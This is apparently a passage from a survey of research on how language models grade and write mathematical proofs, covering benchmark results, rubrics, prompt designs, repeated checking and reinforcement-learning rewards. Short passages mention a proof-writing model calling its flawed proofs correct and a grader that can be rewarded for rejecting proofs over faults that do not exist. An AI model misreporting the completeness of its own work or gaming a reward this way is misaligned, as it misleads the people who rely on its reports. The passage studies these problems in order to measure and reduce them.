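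Skill at proving was a poor predictor of skill at grading. Claude Opus 4.8 was the second-best prover at undergraduate level but had the lowest harmonic mean as a grader. On the 31 doctoral problems that appear in both tests, better provers rejected more invalid proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78) but tended to accept fewer valid ones (−0.49). GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted only 53% of the valid proofs for those problems. These results suggest that the stronger provers were mainly stricter graders, though the subset has only 91 proofs.

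Grading errors also affect the proving scores. On 94 held-out proofs, the trained grader accepted 79.4% of the valid proofs and rejected 85.0% of the invalid ones. If it is equally accurate on GPT-5.5's undergraduate proofs, and a share p of them are valid, it would pass 0.794p + 0.150(1 − p) of them. Setting this equal to the reported 0.645 gives p of about 0.77. The estimate is rough because the held-out proofs were chosen to be hard to judge, but a correction of about 12 percentage points would be larger than most of the differences between models ranked next to each other.

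### GPT-5.5 as prover and as grader

*AdvancedMathBench* sorts both the faults in GPT-5.5-xhigh's own failed proofs and the faults it missed when grading.

| Type of error | 94 failed proofs | 112 false acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong strategy or misread problem | 43.6% | 9.8% |
| Unsupported assumption or misapplied theorem | 12.8% | 0.9% |
| Reasoning error | 27.7% | 66.1% |
| Structural error | 2.1% | 22.3% |
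| Other | 13.8% | 0.9% |

Reasoning errors include unjustified leaps, circular arguments, false statements and miscalculations. Structural errors are missing necessary parts, such as a case or a derivation, and wrong references to earlier steps. Together, they make up 29.8% of the model's failed proofs and 88.4% of its false acceptances. The developers infer that a model may fail to detect an error in another proof even if it avoids that error in its own.

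These percentages can't establish that, though it may be true, because they come from different sets of proofs. The first column covers GPT-5.5's own proofs, and the second covers proofs by various models, selected for being hard to judge. If most of the invalid proofs in that selection have reasoning errors, most of the ones a grader misses will too, even if it overlooks every type of error equally often. Intern-S2-Preview-35B accepted over 60% of the invalid proofs, so the errors it missed should roughly reflect the whole selection. Reasoning and structural errors make up 84.1% of those missed errors, close to the figure for GPT-5.5.

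Comparing the two graders with each other is fairer because they read the same proofs. GPT-5.5 made 112 false acceptances and Intern made 251. Unjustified leaps account for 51 of GPT-5.5's and 100 of Intern's, while incomplete arguments, the label that includes missing cases, account for 14 and 45. GPT-5.5, the stronger grader, therefore missed about half as many leaps as Intern and about a third as many incomplete arguments. Missing cases may be easier to detect because the problem shows which possibilities the proof has to cover, but the counts are small and the label also covers missing derivations and proofs that stop early. The label also excludes some missing cases. For example, one model replaced the condition |x| > M with x > M, which leaves out large negative x, but this error is labeled as misreading the problem in the published example.

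GPT-5.5 also made 95 false rejections, and 94 of them came from excessive strictness. It often rejected proofs for conventional omissions, equivalent formulations or harmless choices of notation. In a typical error, a grader rejects a valid stability argument because it uses a standard linear approximation without repeating the routine derivation. Intern made only 17 false rejections, but more than twice as many false acceptances as GPT-5.5.

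### Finding the step that fails

A grader may reject a proof without identifying where it goes wrong. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent competition problems, most of which have no short final answer. Experts labelled all 1,860 steps and marked 780 as incorrect because they were wrong, lacked sufficient support, or depended on an earlier mistake.

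GPT-5, the best of the 29 graders, had a harmonic mean of 89.5 for deciding whether a solution contained any error, but only 69.7 for identifying the first incorrect step. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 85.5 and 52.5. A correct verdict is therefore weak evidence that the grader has found the error.

The weaker graders marked nearly every step as correct. GPT-4.1's accuracies on correct and incorrect steps had an average of 56.2 and a harmonic mean of 24.7, which implies that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and detected only about 14% of the incorrect ones.

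One of the missed errors is a missing case in a solution by Claude Sonnet 4. The problem, from the 2024 IMO shortlist, asks for all real numbers α such that

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + ... + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n for every positive integer n. The answer is the even integers. Write α = m + β, where m is an integer and 0 ≤ β < 1. Checking n = 2 and n = 3 leaves two possibilities: m is even and β < 1/3, or m is odd and β ≥ 2/3. To rule out every α that is not an even integer, a proof has to deal with both, except for β = 0 with m even. The model considered only odd m.

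The grader, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, accepted the step, but the human annotators noticed that the model had left out the case of even m with 0 < β < 1/3, which was half of the remaining problem. That case can be proved in a few lines. For even m, the terms with m add up to m · n(n + 1)/2, which is a multiple of n. The rest of the sum is ⌊β⌋ + ⌊2β⌋ + ... + ⌊nβ⌋. If n is the smallest number with nβ ≥ 1, every term here is 0 except the last, which is 1, so the rest adds up to 1, which is not a multiple of n.

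In another example, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two polynomial expressions were equal at one point, then treated them as equal everywhere and concluded that their coefficients must match. The inference is invalid. For example, x² and 2x − 1 are both 1 at x = 1 but differ everywhere else. Seed-OSS-36B accepted this too, without mentioning the generalization.

### What a reference solution and a rubric add

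The graders in these tests had no rubric. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) measured how much a rubric helps in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*. Five experts scored 435 proofs, written by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on a scale from 0 to 7. Six models then graded the same proofs with a reference solution, a rubric, both or neither. The table gives the average distance from the expert score, in points.

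| Grader | Neither | Reference solution | Rubric | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The rubric helped every grader more than the reference solution did, and only o3 did better with both than with the rubric alone. A reference solution shows one way to prove the theorem, but not how many points to deduct for a particular omission. The rubric for the USAMO polynomial problem, which Claude 3.7 had tried to solve by "continuing this logic", caps the score at 5 if the lemma about neighbouring zero coefficients is flawed. It also deducts one point for small gaps, such as not using the fact that two roots differ.

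Without either aid, o3 scored proofs an average of 1.7 points too high when the experts had given them 0 to 2 points. For proofs the experts had given 5 to 7, its scores were 0.8 points lower than with both aids. Ma and colleagues suggest that a grader without these materials can't judge how much progress a proof makes towards a solution. Their best grader, ProofGrader, takes the median of five o3 gradings made with both aids, and its scores differ from the experts' by an average of 0.93 points. When used to choose the best of 16 proofs of the same problem, it picked proofs that averaged 4.14 points. An o3 grader that could only answer "correct" or "incorrect" picked proofs that averaged 2.48, and always picking the best proof would have given an average of 4.62.

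Part of the improvement comes from sharing the experts' rubric. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a different rubric for the same problems, written by the same model or another one, its scores moved further from the experts'. If a rubric only helped the grader find errors, another good rubric should have worked about as well, but the new ones may have been worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the original rubrics from reference solutions, and the experts judged about 85% of them to be of good quality.

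### Points for steps that rest on a broken one

Ospanov and colleagues, who planted the errors in USAMO 2025 solutions described earlier, found that a rubric can also make a weak grader worse. They measured agreement with the experts on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance, and large differences count more than small ones. The two human annotators reached 0.76. With scores averaged over 16 gradings, adding a rubric and reference solution raised agreement from 0.48 to 0.59 for GPT-5 and from 0.42 to 0.69 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but lowered it from 0.53 to 0.43 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.28 to 0.08 for Qwen3-8B.

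The reason is that the rubric lists the parts of a correct proof, and the grader awarded points for each part that seemed to be present. This is clearest in a faulty solution to Problem 6, about sharing cupcakes, which the experts gave no points. The solution first links people to individual cupcakes, which is the wrong model of the problem. It then applies Hall's theorem, which gives a condition for matching everyone with a different item. Without the rubric, GPT-5 mini labeled the first step a fatal flaw and gave the solution 0.75 points on average. With the rubric, it still gave no points for the first step, but it gave partial credit for Hall's theorem, even though its assessment stated that this step relied on the mistaken definition. The average score rose to 5.62.

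GPT-5 mini reached opposite conclusions about an unjustified claim in a solution to Problem 3, depending on whether it had the rubric. The solution builds a sequence of points and relies on the squared distance falling by at least 1 from each point to the next. Without the rubric, the grader wrote that the inequality was "asserted without clear derivation". With the rubric, it called this step "clear and valid" and gave the solution 7 points every time, though the experts had given it 1.

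Repeating the grading does not help much if the same mistake recurs. Gemini 3 Pro's 16 gradings agreed with one another for 38 of the 48 solutions, and a majority vote was still 1.4 points too generous on average. Ospanov and colleagues therefore developed MABGrader, which has the model write the strongest defence of each grade from 0 to 7. The same model then rates how well a defence holds up. After rating each defence once, the program chooses which to rate next by finding the grade with the largest value of

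m + c√(2 ln t / N),

where m is the average rating of that grade's defence, N is how often the model has rated it, t is the round, and c is 0.25. The first term favours defences that have done well, and the second favours those with few ratings.

With 16 ratings, MABGrader raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts from 0.45 to 0.63 and cut its average excess above the experts' grades to 0.34 points. Most of the benefit seems to come from writing and rating the defences. With Qwen3.5-27B, rating every defence five times gave an agreement of 0.56, while the selection formula gave 0.57 with fewer ratings. MABGrader also breaks ties in favour of the lower grade, which may help to correct models that grade too high. It turned Qwen3.5-27B's average excess of 1.8 points into a deficit of 1.0, and it barely improved DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which already graded too low.

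Results are similar for university-level proofs. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared 48 experts' scores for more than 1,300 proofs by five models with those of seven automatic graders. In their comments, the experts objected to missing assumptions and broken logical dependencies, while the automatic graders often gave partial credit for a persuasive structure. One model, for example, assumed that a graph was finite so that its induction would end, which left out infinite graphs. The experts routinely took off half to three-quarters of the marks for such assumptions.

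If a score of at least 0.9 out of 1 counts as a pass, GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate of 72.2% was the closest to the experts' 67.7%, but the model disagreed with the experts on about one proof in five. It passed 39.6% of the proofs they failed and failed 12.3% of those they passed, and these errors largely cancel out in the overall rate.

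### Missed gaps or different standards?

Some of the disagreement is about standards. GPT-5.5 objected to conventional omissions, and mathematicians differ on such judgments. Gonzalez and colleagues found the same problem in complex analysis, where DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 lower than the experts did. The experts accepted implicit steps in standard integrations, while the graders required them to be written out. Ma and colleagues also found that one reason ProofGrader gave too few points was that it demanded too much detail.

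*AdvancedMathBench* labels a proof correct only if the annotators found no errors, including recoverable ones. When a proof skips a routine estimate, accepting it is therefore a false acceptance if the annotators recorded the omission as a recoverable error, and rejecting it for the omission is a false rejection if they considered the omission conventional. In 11 of GPT-5.5's 112 false acceptances, the error is a harmless one, a wrong reference to an earlier step, which by definition leaves the statement itself correct. The published table doesn't separate fatal from recoverable errors, so the number of serious gaps among the other 101 is unknown.

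A uniformly stricter or more lenient standard can't explain the whole pattern, though. A grader that was stricter than the experts would reject valid proofs but should rarely accept invalid ones, and GPT-5.5 did both about a hundred times. Its standard could be stricter for some kinds of step and more lenient for others. DeepSeek-V3's scores vary in this way, too high in some subjects and too low in complex analysis.

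Other failures are hard to attribute to standards. Seed-OSS-36B accepted, without mentioning any problem, the conclusion that two polynomials are identical because they agree at one point, a step that no reasonable standard allows. GPT-5 mini called the same inequality both unsupported and valid, which it would not have done if it had been applying a settled rule about detail. In the cupcake solution, the grader noticed the flaw but did not work out its consequences, so it neither overlooked the gap nor considered it harmless.

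A grader who accepts a proof with a gap may have missed the gap or may be applying a different standard. One way to find out is to point out the gap and ask again, as the researchers did with the 109 mathematicians who judged the calculus proof. MABGrader comes close to doing this, because the model has to rate an argument for a low grade that is based on the flaw. When Gemini 3 Pro graded a cupcake solution directly, it gave 5.25 points on average. When it rated the arguments for different grades, it gave full marks to the argument that the broken first step made everything after it worthless, and very low marks to the arguments for high grades. Its original score therefore did not reflect a standard that it still applied once the flaw was spelled out.

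One solution to Problem 5 has an off-by-one error in an index, and the experts gave it 5 points. Gemini 3 Pro gave it 7 in all 16 direct gradings, and in one of them dismissed the error as a copying slip. When the model rated the defences, it gave full marks both to that reading and to the argument that the error left a significant gap in the induction. MABGrader returned the experts' score of 5 only because it breaks ties in favour of the lower grade.

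## Experiments with prompts, repeated checking and training to find or prevent gaps

Gemini 3 Pro's grading of the cupcake solution showed that a grader can miss a gap that it is able to detect. Researchers have tried giving graders more specific instructions, repeating the checks and training the graders further. They have also used these methods on the models that write the proofs. In most of these experiments, the models caught more invalid proofs, but they often rejected more valid ones too.

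### Instructions that describe a gap

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, had six models grade olympiad proofs that human experts had already marked. They noticed that gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, sometimes accepted a flawed proof by repeating its reasoning and agreeing with it. At other times it made up a missing argument and passed the proof as if the writer had supplied it, as in their example of a proof with an incomplete case analysis.

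The researchers then had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, write and refine prompts until at least one of them led gpt-oss-120b to the right error in almost every one of 140 flawed proofs. One of the resulting 12 prompts is called "Justification Gap Finder". It defines a gap as a step that does any of the following:

- claims a non-trivial result with a phrase such as "it is clear that"
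- appeals to induction or repetition without carrying it out
- asserts an equality, inequality or divisibility with no intermediate steps
- says that an argument "extends" without proving it
- splits up a congruence or divisibility argument without checking that the parts are compatible
- manipulates an expression without checking that the manipulation is allowed

The grader has to consider whether each step would need more justification in a competition, and fail the proof if an essential step does.

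Claude 3.7's "continuing this logic" fits the second item exactly, but a missing case may match nothing on the list. The proof that starts with "let n = 2m" has no suspicious phrases, and every calculation is correct. Another prompt from the same study is better suited to missing cases. Under "Entailment Analysis", the grader writes down precisely what the problem requires, then what the proof establishes, and compares the two. Here the problem requires the result for every whole number n ≥ 0, but the proof establishes it only for even n.

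Using all 12 prompts, gpt-oss-120b found 137 of the 140 errors, although the paper's introduction gives the number missed as five. With the most effective single prompt, "Extreme Skeptic", it found only 108. The agent had refined the prompts on these same proofs, so the figures probably overstate how well the prompts would work on others. GPT-5 mini had labelled the errors with help from reference solutions and rubrics, and the researchers inspected only 15 of its labels. With the same prompts, a different small model, Qwen3.5-35B, found 90 errors.

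When used alone, some of the 12 prompts written to find errors made gpt-oss-120b reject more than a third of valid proofs. Naik and colleagues therefore ran a second search for a set of prompts that grades well overall. The final version makes 12 calls to the model, five with a general grading prompt and one with each of seven specialized prompts. A proof passes if at least eight calls accept it. On one of the three datasets, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on valid proofs and its accuracy on invalid ones) from 75.5% to 85.2%. The share of proofs on which it gave the same verdict all three times rose from 76.8% to 92.0%.

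Varying the prompts mattered more than the number of calls. Merging all the instructions into one long prompt worked only about as well as an ordinary prompt, and repeating the best single prompt 12 times worked less well than the varied set. A strict existing prompt that demands step-by-step checking brought false acceptances close to zero for most models, but it made GPT-5.2 reject so many valid proofs that its balanced accuracy fell by 27.3 points.

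### A rule for which gaps are serious

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes OSVerify, a method for grading proofs when a mathematician has, say, a hundred candidates and time to read ten. A grader that reports every omission is of little use in this situation. Valid solutions to hard problems are rare, so the grader should almost never discard one, but within that limit it should discard as many invalid solutions as possible. In OSVerify, one set of model calls reads the whole proof, then its halves and quarters, and lists possible errors. A separate set judges whether each listed error matters.

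The search instructions define a gap as critical if the proof depends on the step and a competent reader could not fill the gap by standard methods. The model should ignore routine algebra, well-known theorems, obvious typos and mistakes in optional remarks. Critical gaps include an induction without a base case, an unjustified "without loss of generality", and a case analysis that omits a required sign, parity or range of a parameter. For example, solving ax = b by writing x = b/a omits the case a = 0.

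The general definition and the list of examples differ on whether the gap is critical in the proof that omits the odd numbers. It isn't critical under the definition, because any competent reader can do the odd calculation, even though the proof depends on it. But the examples of critical gaps include omitting a parity case. The instructions later resolve this in favour of reporting the gap, by including missing cases among the things a reader should not have to add. In effect, Nie and colleagues hold missing cases to a stricter standard than unjustified claims. This seems reasonable, since an omitted case can change the answer even when it is easy to check, as n = 1 did in Chen's problem.

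The second set of calls labels each proposed error as not real, minor or substantial, by a standard that depends on the kind of proof. For olympiad solutions, leaving out a non-trivial argument that the result needs is a substantial error. For research problems, the grader accepts an expert's sketch, so a gap is minor even if the omitted lemma is hard, provided the approach is coherent and nobody has found a reason why it fails. The Seldens' "gap" showed that this kind of explicit statement about readers is necessary.

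The table shows the percentage of invalid proofs each method rejects when it may reject at most 5% of valid ones. "Voting" means asking the model for 16 verdicts on the whole proof and rejecting it if enough of them are negative.

| Proofs | gpt-oss-120b, voting | gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify | gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify after training | GPT-5 mini, voting | GPT-5 mini, OSVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
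| Putnam contest | 38.4 | 70.4 | 89.6 | 58.1 | 82.9 |
| Hard2Verify | 69.2 | 84.7 | 83.2 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
| Research problems | 35.9 | 58.0 | 62.3 | 42.6 | 60.0 |

OSVerify did better than voting in every comparison, but the size of the gain is uncertain. In the Putnam set, the valid proofs are official solutions and the invalid ones are by language models, so a grader could judge some of them correctly from style alone. In Hard2Verify, models wrote both kinds, and GPT-5 mini gained less than three points. The researchers also set the rejection thresholds on the same proofs they used to report results. When they set the threshold on separate Putnam solutions instead, OSVerify with gpt-oss-120b rejected 45 of 58 invalid proofs and 2 of 50 valid ones, so the result does not depend on reusing the same proofs. They did not test the severity rule separately, so it is unclear how much of the improvement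 comes from the rule and how much from judging errors one at a time.

### The arithmetic of repeated checks

A simpler way to catch more gaps is to check the proof several times and pass it only if every check accepts it. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, call this pessimistic verification. If each check has a probability q of rejecting a proof, independently of the others, then n checks reject it with probability

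1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If the checks are independent, a flaw that one check finds 40% of the time would have a 1 − 0.6⁸, or 98%, chance of being found by at least one of eight checks. If each check wrongly rejects a valid proof 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of the eight would reject it is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%.

If a flaw is hard to see and most checks miss it, a majority vote will usually accept the proof, and adding checks makes this more likely. Huang and colleagues found that majority voting barely changed a grader's performance, while requiring unanimous acceptance improved it steadily as they added checks.

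Real checks are far from independent, as *AdvancedMathBench* shows. Its developers applied eight checks by their trained verifier to the 94 held-out proofs.

| | One check | Eight checks, if independent | Eight checks, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid proofs rejected | 77.0% | over 99.9% | 85.0% |
| Valid proofs accepted | 81.4% | 19% | 79.4% |

The middle column is calculated as if every proof were equally hard to judge. But a model tends to give the same verdict each time it checks the same proof. Suppose that a grader always finds the flaw in 75% of invalid proofs, has a one-in-six chance of finding it in another 12%, and never finds it in the remaining 13%. One check would reject 77% of the invalid proofs, and eight would reject about 84%, close to the measured figure. Further checks would never catch the last 13%. This consistency also makes repeated checks less likely to reject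 valid proofs, since a model that accepts one the first time will usually accept it again.

Repeated checking rejects a larger share of valid proofs in some sets than in others. Nie and colleagues tried the unanimous rule with 16 checks by GPT-5 mini. On Hard2Verify, it raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 66.3% to 82.9% without rejecting any of the 37 valid ones. On the Putnam and research proofs, the same model and rule rejected more than 10% of the valid proofs. Adding votes also didn't help when the researchers could choose the best threshold. With the same 5% limit on false rejections, going from 16 to 64 votes by gpt-oss-120b changed the share of invalid Putnam proofs rejected from 41.4% to 39.7%.

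If repeated checks fail because they repeat the same oversight, varying them should help. In the "progressive" version of pessimistic verification, the model checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, stopping after seven checks or as soon as one finds an error. On 1,000 olympiad proofs, GPT-5 mini rejected 81.6% of invalid proofs with this method, up from about 66% (worked out from its harmonic mean), but accepted only 85.0% of valid proofs, down from 91.7%. Naik and colleagues' varied prompts use the same idea.

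### When the rejected proof really was flawed

Some of the proofs that the dataset marked as correct may have been invalid. Huang and colleagues manually reviewed proofs with this label that graders had rejected under the progressive method. They sorted the graders' objections into critical errors (including skipped steps that are hard to fill), minor errors and nonsense.

| Grader | Critical | Minor | Nonsense |
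|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

Of the 50 rejections by the three stronger models that had been counted as false, 27 identified a serious fault that the human annotators had missed. Almost all of the small Qwen model's objections were unfounded. The reviewers were judging their own method and looked at no more than 20 cases per model, so the exact proportions mean little.

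Nie and colleagues found the same problem in Hard2Verify. After re-examining its labels, they changed five of the 42 proofs marked valid to invalid. In one of them, a large rectangle is divided into smaller ones, no three of which share a corner. The proof claims that every cut must then run all the way across the large rectangle, dividing it into parallel strips. A counterexample is a 2 × 2 square whose top half is left whole and whose bottom half is cut into two unit squares. The vertical cut stops at the top rectangle's lower side, at a point that is a corner of only two rectangles. The rest of the proof counts moves along the strips, so it fails too.

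Label errors of this kind make strict graders look worse than they are, because a strong model's false rejection rate on a benchmark partly reflects the annotators' mistakes. These errors don't justify GPT-5.5's objections to conventional omissions in *AdvancedMathBench*.

### Asking the writer to check its own proof

The easiest way to prevent gaps would be to tell the model writing the proof to look for them. Guo and colleagues, who built RFMDataset, tried this with prompts that ask for reflection. With the combined version of these prompts, the pass rates of three models rose from 24.5% to 29.0%, from 21.0% to 23.5% and from 37.0% to 37.5%. On 200 problems, that is nine, five and one more accepted proofs. A pass rate near 25% on that many problems has a standard error of about three percentage points, so chance could account for much of these increases.

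Feedback in a separate step has worked better. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a loop that uses one model for every task. The model writes a solution and tries to improve it. A second prompt then has it act as a verifier and list the solution's faults, and it may review that list to remove mistaken objections. It then revises the solution and checks it again. The program accepts a solution only after it passes five checks.

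The verifier must classify each fault as a critical error or a justification gap. A critical error breaks the chain of reasoning, as when a proof infers A − C > B − D from A > B and C > D. (With 5 > 4 and 3 > 0, this would give 2 > 4.) A justification gap is a step whose conclusion may be true but whose argument is incomplete. The prompt's example is exchanging a limit and an integral without explanation, the step the 109 mathematicians disagreed about.

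When the verifier finds a justification gap, it assumes that the step's conclusion holds and continues checking, so that it can also find later gaps. When it finds a critical error, it skips whatever depends on the error but still checks independent parts, such as the other cases of a case analysis.

Huang and Yang report that the loop solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO with each of three models. In MathArena's earlier evaluation, each model wrote 32 solutions per problem and chose its best one for grading. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 31.6% of the points, Grok 4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. The evidence for the loop's IMO result is the published proofs. MathArena tested the loop more independently by running it with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 competition for university students. It scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for the model alone.

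Neither comparison isolates the verifier's effect, because the loop also gives the model much more time to think. Huang and Yang did not measure the verifier's accuracy. In their experience, it seldom misses critical errors but sometimes flags steps that mathematicians would consider trivial.

The loop failed on Problem 6 with all three models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's attempt contains a missing case. The problem is to place rectangular tiles on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that each row and each column has exactly one uncovered square, using as few tiles as possible. The model found an arrangement with 4,048 tiles and tried to prove that no smaller number works. It claimed that every tile lies either entirely to the left of the uncovered squares in its rows or entirely to the right. A 4 × 4 grid shows what this leaves out. Letters mark the tiles and dots the uncovered squares:

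```
A . B B
A C C .
. C C D
E E . D
```

Tile C is to the left of the uncovered square in the second row and to the right of the one in the third. The model's reasoning would give a minimum of 2n − 2 tiles for an n × n grid, which is 4,048 for n = 2025 and 6 for n = 4. This arrangement for n = 4 has only five tiles, so the omitted case makes the conclusion false.

Huang and colleagues later used a similar loop to compare ways of verifying. They ran Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, on the same six problems and graded the results by hand. It earned 13 of 42 points without a loop, 17 with 12 repeated checks of the whole proof, and 22 with progressive checks. Most of the improvement came from Problem 3, which went from 0 to 7 points, while the score on Problem 5 fell from 6 to 4. With one graded solution per problem, these differences are only suggestive. The two loops also used roughly eight to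 ten times as many tokens as the direct attempt.

A newer model did worse than Huang and Yang's procedure, which solved five problems, perhaps because Huang and Yang ran their procedure repeatedly to obtain a correct solution and each team graded its own results.

### Training a grader to give the right reasons

Unlike instructions in a prompt, reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model produces many responses, receives a numerical reward for each, and is adjusted to make highly rewarded responses more likely. If a model trained to grade proofs is rewarded only for correct verdicts, it can receive the full reward for rejecting a flawed proof even when the fault it cites doesn't exist.

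*AdvancedMathBench* tested different ways of training its verifier. In one version, the reward depended only on the verdict. In another, it also depended on how well the verifier's reasons matched the experts' notes. Later versions built on the second by adding further components one after another.

| Verifier | Invalid proofs rejected | Valid proofs accepted | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B before training | 51.6 | 76.1 | 61.5 |
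| Trained on verdicts only | 67.3 | 65.5 | 66.4 |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 72.1 | 66.1 | 69.0 |
| With more expert-annotated proofs | 79.8 | 56.8 | 66.4 |
| With about 1,200 more valid proofs | 77.0 | 81.4 | 79.1 |
| With eight checks | 85.0 | 79.4 | 82.1 |
| GPT-5.5-xhigh, for comparison | 80.0 | 63.2 | 70.6 |

Rewarding reasons raised the rejection rate for invalid proofs by 4.8 percentage points. If about half of the 94 proofs are invalid, this is a difference of only two or three proofs.

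The balance of the training data had a much larger effect. The additional annotated proofs were hard cases, mostly invalid, and training on them made the verifier so strict that it accepted only 56.8% of valid proofs. To correct this, the developers had models repair faulty proofs according to the experts' suggestions, and kept the repairs that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 approved. The verifier then accepted 81.4% of valid proofs and became only slightly worse at rejecting invalid ones. Since GPT-5.5 accepts many invalid proofs, some of the repaired proofs probably still have gaps, which would teach the verifier to overlook such gaps.

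Nie and colleagues found a similar benefit from checking reasons when they trained the part of OSVerify that judges proposed errors. The trained model rejected 84.8% of invalid Putnam proofs at the 5% limit when they treated every error proposed for an invalid proof as real, and 89.6% when they first removed the proposals that looked mistaken. Removing them gave a gain of 2.3 points on research problems and 0.6 on Hard2Verify.

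### Rewarding complete proofs

A trained grader can also supply the reward for a model that writes proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system. Mathematical experts scored model-written proofs as 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if the logic was sound but had minor errors or omitted details, and 0 if they had fatal errors or critical gaps. The researchers trained a verifier to predict these scores, and a "meta-verifier" to check whether the faults the verifier reported were real and justified its score. After they added this check to the verifier's reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, though they measured that quality with the meta-verifier itself.

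The proof writer then learned from the verifier. It had to follow each proof with an assessment of its own work, because the researchers had noticed that it tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Its reward was

0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m,

where s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the writer gave itself, and m, between 0 and 1, is the quality of the self-assessment. A complete proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. A proof that omits some details earns up to 0.62 if the writer admits it, and at most 0.50 if it claims to be complete. For a fatally flawed proof, the figures are 0.24 and 0. So the writer gains by filling a gap, and if it can't, it gains by saying so. Under final-answer grading, all of these solutions would earn the same reward as long as the answer was right.

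The instructions also require a proof of any result cited from a paper. This rules out relying on invented results like the "Fair Partition Lemma" that Gemini 2.5 Pro used on the 2025 USAMO.

For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs, checked each 64 times, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Experts judged that it had solved five of six problems from the 2025 IMO and earned 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam. Shao and colleagues report that when the model did not fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its proof. Few of the models in the 2025 USAMO study had done this.

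These scores are for the whole system, including a very large amount of checking. The researchers also report that the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems with no revision. But their own verifier graded those proofs, and only their model had been trained to get high grades from it.

### Do final-answer rewards teach models to skip steps?

Many developers have trained reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, because a program can check these with little computation. A common explanation for gaps is that this practice teaches models to skip justification. In the inequality problem from IneqMath, for example, a solver who tried a = b = c = ½ and stopped would get the full reward. Final-answer rewards may only fail to teach justification, or they may make it worse.

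Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, collected solutions to 146 competition problems from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, both trained with rewards based on the final answer. Graduate students with competition experience checked the reasoning. The final answer was correct in 80.1% of the solutions, but the reasoning was sound in only 39.7%. The gap was widest on IMO problems, where none of the 13 solutions with correct answers had sound reasoning.

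The study shows that a correct answer is weak evidence of a correct argument, as *Brains vs. Bytes* also found. It can't show that the reward caused the poor reasoning, because it didn't test the same models before that training or with a different reward. Without such rewards, the models might have reasoned even worse.

*Right Is Not Enough* also warns that flawed solutions contaminate the data developers use to train later models, saying that 57.7% of sampled solutions to problems from one such dataset contain reasoning flaws. But the paper's table gives 57.7% as the share of correct answers from that source with *sound* reasoning. Unless the two figures match by coincidence, the warning misstates the result, and 42.3% of those correct answers have flawed reasoning.

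Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran a controlled comparison on grade-school word problems, which are much simpler than proofs. They trained models with feedback on either the final answer or the reasoning steps. Both kinds of feedback led to similar rates of wrong answers, but to get correct reasoning the researchers needed feedback on the steps or a learned reward that imitated it. In their best results, 3.4% of solutions with correct answers contained reasoning errors, down from 14.0% in the best earlier work. These figures come from different systems, so the reward alone does not explain the drop.

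This supports the weaker version of the claim. However, the evidence is old and comes from models far less capable than those of 2026, and a wrong step in a word problem differs from a missing reason in a proof. The later comparisons of rewards in *AdvancedMathBench* suggest the same conclusion, but they concern models that grade proofs. Shao and colleagues make the same argument about models that write proofs, but they do not report a version of their own proof-writing model trained only on final answers.

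The gaps may instead come from the text that language models learn from, since mathematicians leave out steps on purpose. A model could pick up "it is easy to show" from textbooks before it received any reward, without learning when the phrase is warranted. To test whether rewarding correct answers causes more gaps, researchers could train copies of one model on the same problems, rewarding one copy for correct answers and the other for complete proofs, and have experts count the gaps before and after. If gaps became more frequent in the copy rewarded for answers, the reward would be responsible for the increase, but if they stayed about as frequent, the habit would have come from somewhere else.

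## What proof assistants reveal about gaps

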